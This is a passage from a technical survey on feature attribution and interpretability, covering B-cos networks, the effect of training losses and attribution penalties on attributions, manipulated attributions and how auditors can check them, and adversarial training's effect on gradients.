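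Small design details mattered as much as B. When Arya and colleagues let batch normalization in the ResNet-18 subtract its stored average again, localisation fell from 86.8% to 28.8%, while accuracy fell by only half a point. B-cos networks score each position of the final feature maps and then average the scores, as BagNet does. Averaging the features before scoring them lowered localisation to 63.8% but left accuracy unchanged.

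Converting an existing network was 4.7 times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy for DenseNet-121, and 9 times faster for ViT-S. These figures exclude the original training, which the developer can skip only if a suitable network already exists. Two of the largest converted transformers did not reach the accuracy of their counterparts trained from scratch.

The converted networks were often more accurate than the standard ones they came from, but they had trained for 90 more epochs. A fairer comparison gives the standard networks the same extra training.

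| Network | Standard | Standard, trained further | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 72.1% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

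With equal training, the B-cos convolutional networks lost almost no accuracy. The four vision transformers lost less the larger they were, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 0.2 for the largest. When the weights were rescaled to length 1 after all, ViT-B reached 76.9%, above the standard network. The improved ResNet-50 in the second row lost 3.6 points in conversion, but it lost almost as much when it was fine-tuned the same way without being converted. The fine-tuning recipe therefore seems to be the problem, and a developer with a very well-trained network would need a better recipe.

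### CLIP

Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in a shared space. CLIP can classify images without task-specific training by comparing each image with descriptions such as "a photo of a cow". They trained the converted image network to reproduce the original's representations, using either ImageNet or CC3M, a collection of captioned images. They left the text network unchanged, so the explanations cover only the image.

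With ImageNet as training data, accuracy fell only from 60% to 59% on ImageNet and from 86% to 83% on pets. It fell more on specialised tasks, from 54% to 37% on car models, from 58% to 38% on handwritten digits and from 35% to 21% on traffic signs. Training on CC3M kept traffic-sign accuracy higher, at 32%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 52%. The losses may come more from the limited training data than from the B-cos layers, but Arya and colleagues didn't fine-tune a standard CLIP in the same way to separate the two effects.

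The attribution for CLIP's actual output spread over much of the image, although it still localised objects better than Grad-CAM on the original model. Arya and colleagues got much sharper heatmaps by giving more weight to the image positions most similar to the text. But these heatmaps explain a reweighted sum instead of the representation CLIP uses to classify the image, so their better localisation doesn't make them more faithful to CLIP's decision.

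### Text classifiers

Wang and colleagues applied the method to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They removed all biases, set B to 1.5 and converted each model while fine-tuning it for its task. They also removed the tanh from the final classification layers. Tanh fits the matrix formula only as the factor tanh(z)/z, which is numerically unstable when z is near zero.

Wang and colleagues report that BERT loses about 1% accuracy on news topics (AG News) and hate speech (HateXplain), but the averages in their ablation study imply a loss of 2.1 points on hate speech, from 80.77% to 78.64%. On film reviews (IMDB), accuracy fell by 4.21 points, from 94.06% to 89.85%, so the classifier made about 70% more errors. Converting BERT and then pre-training it for 20 more epochs on Wikipedia raised accuracy on film reviews to 91.75%.

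The table gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The middle columns show the best post-hoc method on each version of BERT.

| Task | Standard BERT, best post-hoc | B-cos BERT, best post-hoc | B-cos BERT, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.16 | 57.99 | 64.22 |
| Film reviews | 58.29 | 70.05 | 75.33 |
| Hate speech | 44.86 | 44.93 | 59.66 |

The last two columns compare attributions on the same model, and the built-in explanation leads by 5 to 6 points on two tasks and by almost 15 on the third. Comparing the first and last columns overstates its advantage, because they involve two different models, which may differ in calibration and in how they react to masked words.

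Wang and colleagues also joined pieces of text from different classes and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct piece, much like the grid pointing game for images. The B-cos explanation scored 87.92% on news and 77.57% on hate speech, higher than every post-hoc method on either model. On film reviews it scored 70.27%, slightly below a sampling estimate of Shapley values on standard BERT (71.29%).

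Part of the benefit comes from the formula W(x)x rather than from alignment. With B = 1, the hate-speech model still had a comprehensiveness of 57.19, compared with 59.66 at B = 1.5. Wang and colleagues also computed W(x)x for the standard BERT, leaving out its biases. This scored 70.20% on joined texts, above the best post-hoc method on that model (67.17%), but its comprehensiveness of 44.92 was no better than that of the other methods.

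The explanations for 100 film reviews took 0.08 seconds to compute, compared with 0.76 seconds for the fastest of the strong post-hoc methods and 6.82 seconds for LIME. They also needed about an eighth of the memory or less.

A high B made the classifier worse. Fewer tokens received a noticeable score, and comprehensiveness fell when B rose above 1.5. The model also relied more on misleading words. Of the test examples containing the word "black", 49.0% were labelled toxic. The standard model classified 52.9% of these examples as toxic, and the B-cos model classified 56.9% as toxic at B = 1.5 and 73.5% at B = 2.5. At B = 2.5, the B-cos model also classified too many texts as toxic overall and gave more attribution to separator tokens, which carry no meaning. The explanations can help a developer notice such shortcuts.

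All of these models classify whole texts. Wang and colleagues leave other architectures and tasks, which would include text generation, to future work. They came closest to generation when they further pre-trained a B-cos model to predict masked words, but they evaluated the result only as a classifier.

### Graph networks

In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) built B-cos versions of GIN, the graph network that PolyGIN also modifies. GIN sums the values of neighbouring nodes, which preserves the matrix form, so only the small networks that update each node have to change. The output then splits into one score per node.

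They trained the networks on six datasets and measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. In three of the datasets, the nodes that determine the class are known. For these, they compared the known nodes with the same number of highest-scoring nodes. They divided the number of nodes in both sets by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1.

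| Dataset | F1, standard | F1, B-cos | Match, Integrated Gradients on standard | Match, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs with a planted shape | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Molecules with a planted ring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Node patterns in random graphs | 0.69 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Compounds tested against lung cancer | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – |
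| Compounds tested against HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | – | – |

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that the match with known nodes measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, which they consider guaranteed by the exact decomposition. The worked case shows why that guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since Input×Gradient can also decompose an output exactly. The datasets where performance measurably dropped have no known answer to compare the explanations with, so it is unclear whether developers would get better explanations in return for the lost performance.

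Computing an explanation took about 1 millisecond per graph, compared with 60 to 80 for Integrated Gradients. In datasets that describe the bonds between atoms, the network adds the bond features to the neighbours' values, but the node scores leave out the bond features' contribution.

### Strong localisation but a modest IDSDS

Localisation improves greatly, from about 25% for a standard ResNet-50 to about 90% for a B-cos version. But the B-cos ResNet-50's IDSDS of 0.314 is not far above the 0.255 of the best post-hoc method on the standard network, and its lead in FunnyBirds was also small.

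The two tests measure different things. An attribution that put all its positive scores at random places within the correct photograph of a grid would have perfect localisation but an IDSDS of about zero. Böhle and colleagues also smoothed most heatmaps before scoring their localisation.

B-cos networks are also sensitive to missing patches. Even after fine-tuning on images with blank patches, the B-cos ResNet-50 tested by Hesse and colleagues fell from 75.8% to 38.3% accuracy when the patch whose removal did the most harm was blank. This 37.5-point drop was the largest in their comparison. Removing a patch changes the direction of the input to many units, which changes the cosine factors that W(x)x holds constant.

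A single unit shows how this can reverse a ranking. With w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (3, 2) and B = 2, the output is 3.21.

| Scores | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos explanation | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.18 | 2.03 |
| Drop in output after deletion | 1.93 | 2.13 |

The B-cos explanation ranks x₁ first, but deleting x₂ lowers the output more. Input×Gradient gets the order right in this case. Hesse and colleagues scored only the B-cos network's built-in attribution, so it remains open whether Integrated Gradients would have a higher IDSDS on the same network.

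The improvement is modest, but it comes with only a small loss of accuracy. After fine-tuning, the B-cos ResNet-50 was 1.1 points less accurate than the standard one, compared with 8.6 points for BagNet-33.

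## The training loss and penalties on attributions

The loss function used in training can change a network's attributions even if the architecture and the predictions stay the same. Most classifiers train with softmax cross-entropy. Softmax turns the logits z_k into probabilities, and the loss is low when the correct class c has a high probability:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

loss = −log p_c

Adding the same amount δ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^δ, which cancels. The probabilities and the loss don't change, but the logits do, and attribution methods usually explain a logit.

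### Two classifiers with identical predictions

The last layer of a typical classifier computes the logit for class k as w_k·a, where a holds the features from the earlier layers and w_k holds the weights for that class. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights adds v·a to every logit. This amount can differ from image to image, but the predictions stay the same because all the logits for a given image shift equally.

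In an invented example, a photograph has a feature value of 2 for horns and 1 for grass. Classifier B is classifier A with (−1, 4) added to the weights of both classes.

| Horns and grass | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for "sheep" | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Weights for "dog" | −1, 0 | −2, 4 |
| Logits for "sheep" and "dog" | 2, −2 | 4, 0 |
| Probability of "sheep" | 98% | 98% |
| Attribution of the "sheep" logit | 2, 0 | 0, 4 |
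| Attribution of the difference between the logits | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

The "sheep" logit comes entirely from the horns in classifier A and entirely from the grass in classifier B. Each attribution is faithful to its own logit, and both would get a perfect IDSDS. But deleting the grass in classifier B lowers both logits by 4, so the probabilities don't change. A developer who wants to know why the answer was "sheep" rather than "dog" should therefore explain the difference between the logits, which has the same attribution in both classifiers.

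In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) constructed such a pair for a real image network. When LRP was applied to the logit for "bighorn", the localisation score was 65.7% with one classifier and 11.9% with the other. They call the classifiers functionally equivalent, but only their probabilities match, not their logits, so the pair doesn't violate implementation invariance.

Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom. It treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question and passes each logit through σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

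loss = −log σ(z_c) − Σ_{k≠c} log(1 − σ(z_k))

Raising all the logits increases the binary loss for every absent class. If the photograph shows a sheep, the softmax loss in the example is 0.02 for both classifiers, but the binary loss is 0.25 for classifier A and 0.71 for classifier B. Grass appears in photographs of many classes, so the binary loss penalizes a classifier that counts it as evidence for all of them.

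### Retraining only the last layer

To isolate the effect of the loss, Gairola and colleagues froze the backbone (all the layers before the classifier) and trained a new final layer on ImageNet with each loss. The table shows results for ResNet-50 backbones with different pre-training, of which MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO use photographs without labels. The localisation scores are for LRP on grids of nine photographs, where attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 11%.

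| Pre-training | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, binary | Localisation, softmax | Localisation, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |
| CLIP | – | – | 19% | 51% |

The two classifiers in each row use the same features, so the improvement must come from how the last layer combines them. Accuracy changed by less than one point. Integrated Gradients and LIME also localised better with binary cross-entropy.

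The loss matters at least as much for B-cos networks, whose layers reward alignment between weights and inputs. For a B-cos ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels, switching from softmax cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy raised the localisation score of the built-in explanation from 15% to 87%, and accuracy from 72.4% to 73.7%. Böhle and colleagues trained their B-cos networks with binary cross-entropy, so the strong localisation described in the previous section depends on the loss as well as the architecture.

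Gairola and colleagues also tested three ViT-B/16 backbones, whose accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.4 points. With LRP adapted to transformers, localisation on grids rose from 34% to 50% for the backbone pre-trained with labels, from 31% to 43% for the one pre-trained with DINO, and from 48% to 52% for the one pre-trained with MoCo v3. Two other attribution methods for transformers gained at most 5.3 points. On ordinary photographs with boxes around the objects, localisation changed much less, by −0.7 to +2.3 points.

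Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on conventional ResNet-50 backbones. Gairola and colleagues blame shattered gradients for the inconsistency of Input×Gradient. For Grad-CAM, they cite earlier evidence that it often highlights the background in networks pre-trained without labels. Both methods did improve on the backbone pre-trained with labels, Input×Gradient from 10% to 18% and Grad-CAM from 16% to 42%.

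The evidence that binary cross-entropy makes attributions more faithful is weaker. Gairola and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first and measured how stable the prediction remained. On conventional backbones, binary cross-entropy consistently improved stability only with LRP, and results for the other methods were mixed. The test results also depend on the model's calibration, which the loss affects.

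Some of the gain in localisation may reflect where zero lies on the logit scale. With 1,000 classes, binary cross-entropy trains each logit to be negative for nearly all images, so a large part of a typical image can count as evidence against the class. The localisation score excludes negative attribution, which makes a high score easier to reach. The "bighorn" pair shows how much the score can change while the probabilities stay the same. Gairola and colleagues hypothesise that softmax-trained classifiers localise poorly because their logits are free to shift, but the pair proves only that the loss permits such differences in score.

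### Classifiers with several layers

Replacing the single final layer with several B-cos layers improved both accuracy and localisation. The table gives results for Integrated Gradients on conventional ResNet-50 backbones, all with binary cross-entropy.

| Pre-training | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, three B-cos layers | Localisation, one layer | Localisation, three B-cos layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
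| MoCo v2 | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69% | 83% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83% | 85% |
| DINO | 70.6% | 73.1% | 70% | 89% |

The larger classifier makes up about a tenth of the network's parameters. Conventional layers also raised accuracy, but they often lowered localisation on the ImageNet grids. The gain in localisation therefore seems to come from the B-cos layers rather than the extra capacity. Using a B-cos classifier on a published backbone takes much less work than converting the whole network.

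### Attributing before or after softmax

A developer can also avoid the shift by explaining the probability instead of the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of the probability with respect to a feature x_i:

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k · ∂z_k/∂x_i)

The sum is the probability-weighted average of all the logits' derivatives, so anything that raises every logit equally cancels out. In the sheep example, Input×Gradient on the probability gives about (0.07, 0) for both classifiers, so it attributes neither classifier's answer to the grass.

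The scores are small because the gradient of the probability approaches zero as the network's confidence nears 100%. Lerma and Lucas therefore advise explaining the logit when using methods such as Grad-CAM, which take the gradient at one point. They prefer the probability for Integrated Gradients, which also covers points where the confidence is lower. Using the logarithm of the probability rarely made a visible difference. Their argument is theoretical, and they illustrate it with heatmaps from one network.

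Measurements by Hesse and colleagues favour logits more generally. They computed attributions for a ResNet-50 before and after softmax, and almost every method had a lower IDSDS after softmax. However, IDSDS uses the drop in the logit as the true importance of a patch, whereas a probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. For example, blanking a dog in the background can make "cat" more likely without changing the "cat" logit. The result supports explaining logits when the question is about logits, but it doesn't settle whether a user should ask about logits or probabilities.

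### Putting the attribution into the loss

The losses discussed so far affect attributions only indirectly. A developer can also add a term that depends on the attribution itself:

total loss = task loss + λ · Ω(attribution)

The function Ω is large when the attribution has an unwanted property, and λ sets the weight of Ω in the training loss. This penalty is called an attribution prior.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced an early version. A person marks features that should not matter with A_i = 1 and leaves the others at 0. The penalty for each example is

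λ · Σ_i (A_i · ∂/∂x_i Σ_k log p_k)²

which discourages the network from responding to small changes in the marked features. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features instead of enlarging them on relevant ones. Even an important feature can have a small gradient when the network is certain, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same network reached 96% on a version without squares, and with the penalty it reached this accuracy on the images with random squares too. This is strong evidence that the network stopped relying on the square, because the test changed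 the square itself and didn't depend on an attribution.

The penalty weight, λ, is hard to set because the validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the task loss are about equally large. If λ is too high, the network does not learn the task.

Marking every image would also take a lot of work. On small artificial images that either of two rules could classify, Ross and colleagues needed marks on about 5% of the examples to switch the network from one rule to the other. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 marked examples in total (0.2% of the dataset) were enough.

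They also developed a method that doesn't need human marks. After training one network, they marked the features with the largest gradients, trained a second network to avoid them, and repeated the process. On the digits, the second network already ignored the squares. On two categories of online discussion posts, successive networks relied on different words, while training accuracy mostly remained high. Equally accurate networks can therefore have different but faithful attributions, and an expert has to decide which reasons are acceptable.

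### Attribution priors and the health survey

Gradients miss features whose effect has saturated, so a penalty on gradients can miss those features too. Later attribution priors therefore used better attributions. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) allows the penalty Ω to be any differentiable function of the attributions, including one that compares features with one another instead of setting a target for each. It also introduced Expected Gradients, which replaces the fixed baseline of Integrated Gradients with randomly drawn reference samples. Training can use a few samples at each step because the errors average out over many steps.

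Hesse and colleagues tested whether such training takes less computation with their bias-free networks, which need only one backward pass for Integrated Gradients. They used the health survey mentioned earlier, in which a small network predicts who will be alive ten years later. To simulate scarce data, they drew 200 random training and validation sets of 100 people each. The prior favored attributions concentrated on a few of the 118 attributes, which helps prevent overfitting when data are scarce.

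Hesse and colleagues measured performance by how reliably the network ranked survivors above people who had died. Among attribution methods that need one gradient evaluation, the one for bias-free networks gave the best predictions. Expected Gradients on a regular network needed about 32 reference samples to match it and did slightly better with more. They attribute the bias-free method's small disadvantage to its fixed zero baseline and the missing biases.

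The one-pass method saves much more time on large networks. Hesse and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 130 times as long with Expected Gradients, using 32 samples, as with the one-pass method, so training would take months instead of days.

The survey results fit the idea that more faithful attributions make better training targets, but they don't test faithfulness directly. A penalty could also improve predictions because it happens to simplify the network in a useful way.

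### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, proposed a method that needs neither human marks nor a target for the attributions. For each training example x, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the features.
2. Make a copy x̃ in which the k features with the lowest gradients have random values. In text, the word before with a high gradient replaces each low-gradient word.
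3. Minimise the task loss plus λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives the same class probabilities for both inputs, so the network learns not to depend on features with low gradients.

Ismail and colleagues compared networks with and without this training on three text tasks. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240 for gradients and from 0.265 to 0.306 for Integrated Gradients. On the other two tasks, checking claims and comparing sentences, it rose by 0.01 or less. They also measured sufficiency, which is how much the predicted probability falls when only the highest-scoring words remain, so lower is better. On film reviews, it fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for gradients. On the other two tasks, randomly chosen words scored better on sufficiency than every attribution method, even after guided training.

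These comparisons are between different networks, which may differ in calibration. Guided training also exposes the network to inputs that keep only their high-gradient features, which could improve sufficiency without making the attributions more faithful.

Artificial time series provide a better check because their informative features are known. Ismail and colleagues measured how precisely the attributions identified these features, relative to random scores. For a convolutional network with Integrated Gradients, the advantage over random scores rose from 0.233 to 0.291. For a transformer, it fell from 0.061 to 0.044, and most other attribution methods showed no gain on transformers either.

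Guided training doubles the memory needed for each batch. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24 and training needed slightly more epochs, so the whole run took about 3.3 times as long.

### Networks trained to show false attributions

Training can also make attributions misleading. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, trained image classifiers with an extra term that rewarded large gradients in the top left corner, whatever the image showed. The classifiers were as accurate as those trained normally. The extra term targeted only plain gradients, but the heatmaps from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM became uninterpretable too. Unlike the attack on single images described earlier, this manipulation makes heatmaps misleading for ordinary images.

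The gradients are computed correctly, and tiny changes in the corner do affect the output. But the gradients don't describe what happens when larger parts of the image change, though most people would read the heatmap that way. The problem showed up in deletion tests on these classifiers, where removing pixels according to the gradient-based scores gave much worse results than before.

Bhalla and colleagues also propose DiET, an attribution method that is harder to mislead. It fine-tunes a copy of the network by alternating between two steps. The first searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the output when a uniform colour replaces all the others. The second trains the copy to give the same output whether or not the other pixels are replaced, while staying close to the original network's predictions. The attribution consists of the pixels that are not replaced.

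One test of DiET used chest X-rays with a faint patch of noise added to every healthy image. Moving the patch to the images with pneumonia reduced the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0%, so the classifier relied on the patch alone. The table gives the overlap between the patch and the pixels with the highest attribution scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Attribution | Overlap with the patch |
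|---|---|
| DiET | 0.82 |
| FullGrad | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 |

DiET's attributions changed relatively little on the manipulated classifiers. Its copies agreed with the original networks on at least 99.5% of predictions across three datasets. However, the attributions describe the copy, which may use different pixels from the original network even when their predictions agree. The method also requires access to the network and its training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

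### When an auditor relies on the same attributions

When the loss penalizes attributions to a forbidden feature, training can reduce the penalty in two ways. The network can stop using the feature, or it can keep using it in a way that the attribution method doesn't detect.

For example, suppose a feature x is 1 for people who ticked a box on a form and 0 for everyone else, and a network computes σ(100(x − 0.5)). The output is almost exactly 1 for people who ticked the box and almost exactly 0 for everyone else, so the feature determines the output. Yet the gradient at both values is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so a penalty on gradients would be practically zero, and an auditor who checked the gradients would not detect the feature's influence. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give the feature a score of 1 for everyone who ticked the box.

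A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a feature if the network was trained to lower that same score. An auditor needs to know which attributions entered the loss, and should check with a method that was not used in it. A second method that relies on gradients may fail along with the first, since manipulating gradients also spoiled SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. It is more reliable to change the feature and observe the output, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey squares. The auditor in the example could tick and untick the box and see whether the output changes.

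The softmax shift lets a developer change attributions without further training. Adding the same well-chosen vector to the weights of every class can move a logit's attribution from one feature to another without changing any probability. An auditor with access to the weights can undo this by subtracting their average over the classes. Explaining the difference between two logits also removes the effect of the shift.

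Honest developers can also choose a poor target. Hesse and colleagues warn that people may build their own biases into an attribution prior, and suggest that an ethics committee review the priors used in applications that affect the public. The committee would need to see the training loss, because a finished network's attributions can look the same whether training stopped the network from using a feature or only hid that use.

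## Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist such changes. It alters each training input, within a small limit, so as to raise the loss as much as possible, and then trains the network on the result:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

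Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss for input x and correct class y, δ is the change to the input, and ε is the maximum size of δ. This limit usually applies either to each pixel separately or to the total length of δ.

For a deep network, nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it:

1. Start from the image or from a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
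3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change exceeds the limit, shrink it back, and repeat.

With 40 such steps, each update of the weights needs about 40 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

### Why the objective penalises gradients

For example, in a linear model f(x) = w·x, an attacker who can change each feature by at most ε can lower the output by up to ε · Σ|w_i|. With weights of (2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the output can drop by 0.3. Every nonzero weight makes the possible drop larger, so adversarial training keeps a weight only if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the added vulnerability.

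Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, extended the argument to nonlinear networks with two classes. They proved that the average adversarial loss is at most

average loss + ε · (average size of the gradient) + (ε²/2) · (average maximum curvature within the limit)

If the limit applies to each pixel, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The curvature term measures how fast the gradient can change near the input, the same property that governed stability in the section on activation functions. Yeh and colleagues conclude that adversarial training favours small, smooth gradients.

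The inequality alone doesn't prove this, because the adversarial loss can be low while the upper bound is high. For small ε, however, the adversarial loss nearly equals the ordinary loss plus ε times the size of the loss gradient, so adversarial training does penalize large gradients. It is less certain that it penalizes curvature. The proof also assumes a smooth network, which excludes ReLU networks.

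To test the prediction, Yeh and colleagues compared a standard and an adversarially trained network on handwritten digits. They measured the sensitivity and infidelity of the attributions, both of which are better when lower. Sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution when each pixel changes by at most 0.1. For infidelity, they removed random squares from the image, used the attribution to predict the drop in output, and averaged the squared error.

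| Attribution | Sensitivity, standard | Sensitivity, adversarial | Infidelity, standard | Infidelity, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| Attribution computed to minimise infidelity | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

The infidelity results are hard to compare across networks, because halving a network's output divides the squared error by four without improving the attribution. Infidelity fell almost eightfold even for the attribution in the last row, which has the lowest infidelity possible for its network. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from outputs that change less when squares are removed.

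### Gradients that look meaningful

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, noticed that a picture of the loss gradient resembles noise in a standard network but traces the edges and parts that people would consider important in an adversarially trained one. They argue that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them too should come closer to human vision. According to Bhusal and colleagues, Etmann and colleagues (2019) also connected robustness to the alignment between an image and its gradient, in experiments on roughly the small scale of handwritten-digit recognition.

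These observations concern plausibility. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims about the human-like features of robust vision models rest mostly on visualisations. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) cites Guided Backpropagation as a reason for caution. This method discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces sharp heatmaps, but later work proved that it partly reconstructs the image regardless of the network's decision.

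### Retraining tests

Kim and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness with ROAR and with a counterpart that deletes the lowest-scoring pixels instead of the highest-scoring. They used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different strengths, deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and retrained three networks at each level. They scored faithfulness as the advantage over a random ranking of pixels.

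Training against stronger attacks generally improved the scores of both the plain loss gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. It also lowered accuracy, so the networks with the best gradients were the least accurate. The one exception to both trends occurred in the test that deleted the lowest-scoring pixels, for the plain gradient of networks whose training limited the total length of each attack's change to the input.

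Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed a stricter version called DiffROAR. It checks whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the absolute value of the logit's gradient.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of the pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with zeros elsewhere.
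3. Train a new network of the same design on each dataset.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A random ranking scores zero on average. Standard ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes from ImageNet when k was under 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative. Small fully connected networks did better on photographs of house numbers, but no better than random on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and training against stronger attacks raised the scores further.

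Like ROAR, DiffROAR measures what a new network can use rather than what the original network used. The shape of the kept region can also reveal the class. A gradient that traces an object's outline may reveal more about the class this way than one that looks like noise, which would favour adversarially trained networks.

### BlockMNIST

To avoid this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which features were relevant. Each image stacks two blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

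Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the irrelevant block changed almost none of their predictions, so both relied on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients marked both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients marked only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients of standard networks also mark places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. On this version, the standard networks' gradients marked only the digit.

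Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input consists of d blocks, all containing a little noise. One block, chosen at random from the first half, also contains a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on the class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and its width tends to infinity. Earlier theory shows that if training such a network converges, the result separates the classes by the widest possible margin. Shah and colleagues proved that, for this data, there is a widest-margin network whose loss gradient is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on the rest. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or show that training always finds this solution. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, standard training did produce such gradients, while adversarial training produced gradients that singled out the block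 containing the pattern.

An invented example shows how robustness can remove the leakage. An input has five numbers, one of which is +1 or −1 and the rest 0. One network adds them up. Another first moves each number 0.35 closer to zero, setting any within 0.35 of zero to zero, and then adds up the results.

| At the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Adds all values | Ignores small values |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.65 |
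| Gradient | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Output after the worst change of 0.35 per value | −0.75 | 0.30 |

Both networks classify every intact input correctly, but an attacker can reverse the answer of the network that adds everything. The other network ignores small values, which protects it and also removes the gradient from the empty positions.

The gradient of the network that adds everything is correct, because a positive number in any position would raise the output. But this input is zero everywhere except the first position, so Input×Gradient gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for both networks. Multiplying by the input solves the problem here. It might not in BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant block contains bright lines.

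### Why the gradients change

Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in real networks. Other researchers start from the observation that realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. They picture this part as a thin surface called the data manifold.

Kim and colleagues trained a generative model to approximate the surface on three small image datasets, then measured how far adversarial examples lay from it. The examples that fooled adversarially trained networks lay closer to the surface, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. Since an adversarial example is the image plus a step along the loss gradient, the gradients of adversarially trained networks should look more like natural changes to the image. Kim and colleagues conjecture that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions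 in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. They demonstrated this only on artificial data with two features.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a fuller explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Suppose the second of two features is always 0 in the data. The functions 3x₁ and 3x₁ + 4x₂ then give the same output for every input in the data, but their squared gradient lengths are 9 and 25. A penalty on gradients removes the 4 without reducing accuracy, whereas reducing the 3 weakens the response to the feature that matters. Robust training should therefore first make a network insensitive to changes that move an input off the surface on which the data lie. They prove that for very small random noise, this insensitivity is equivalent to the gradient lying along that surface.

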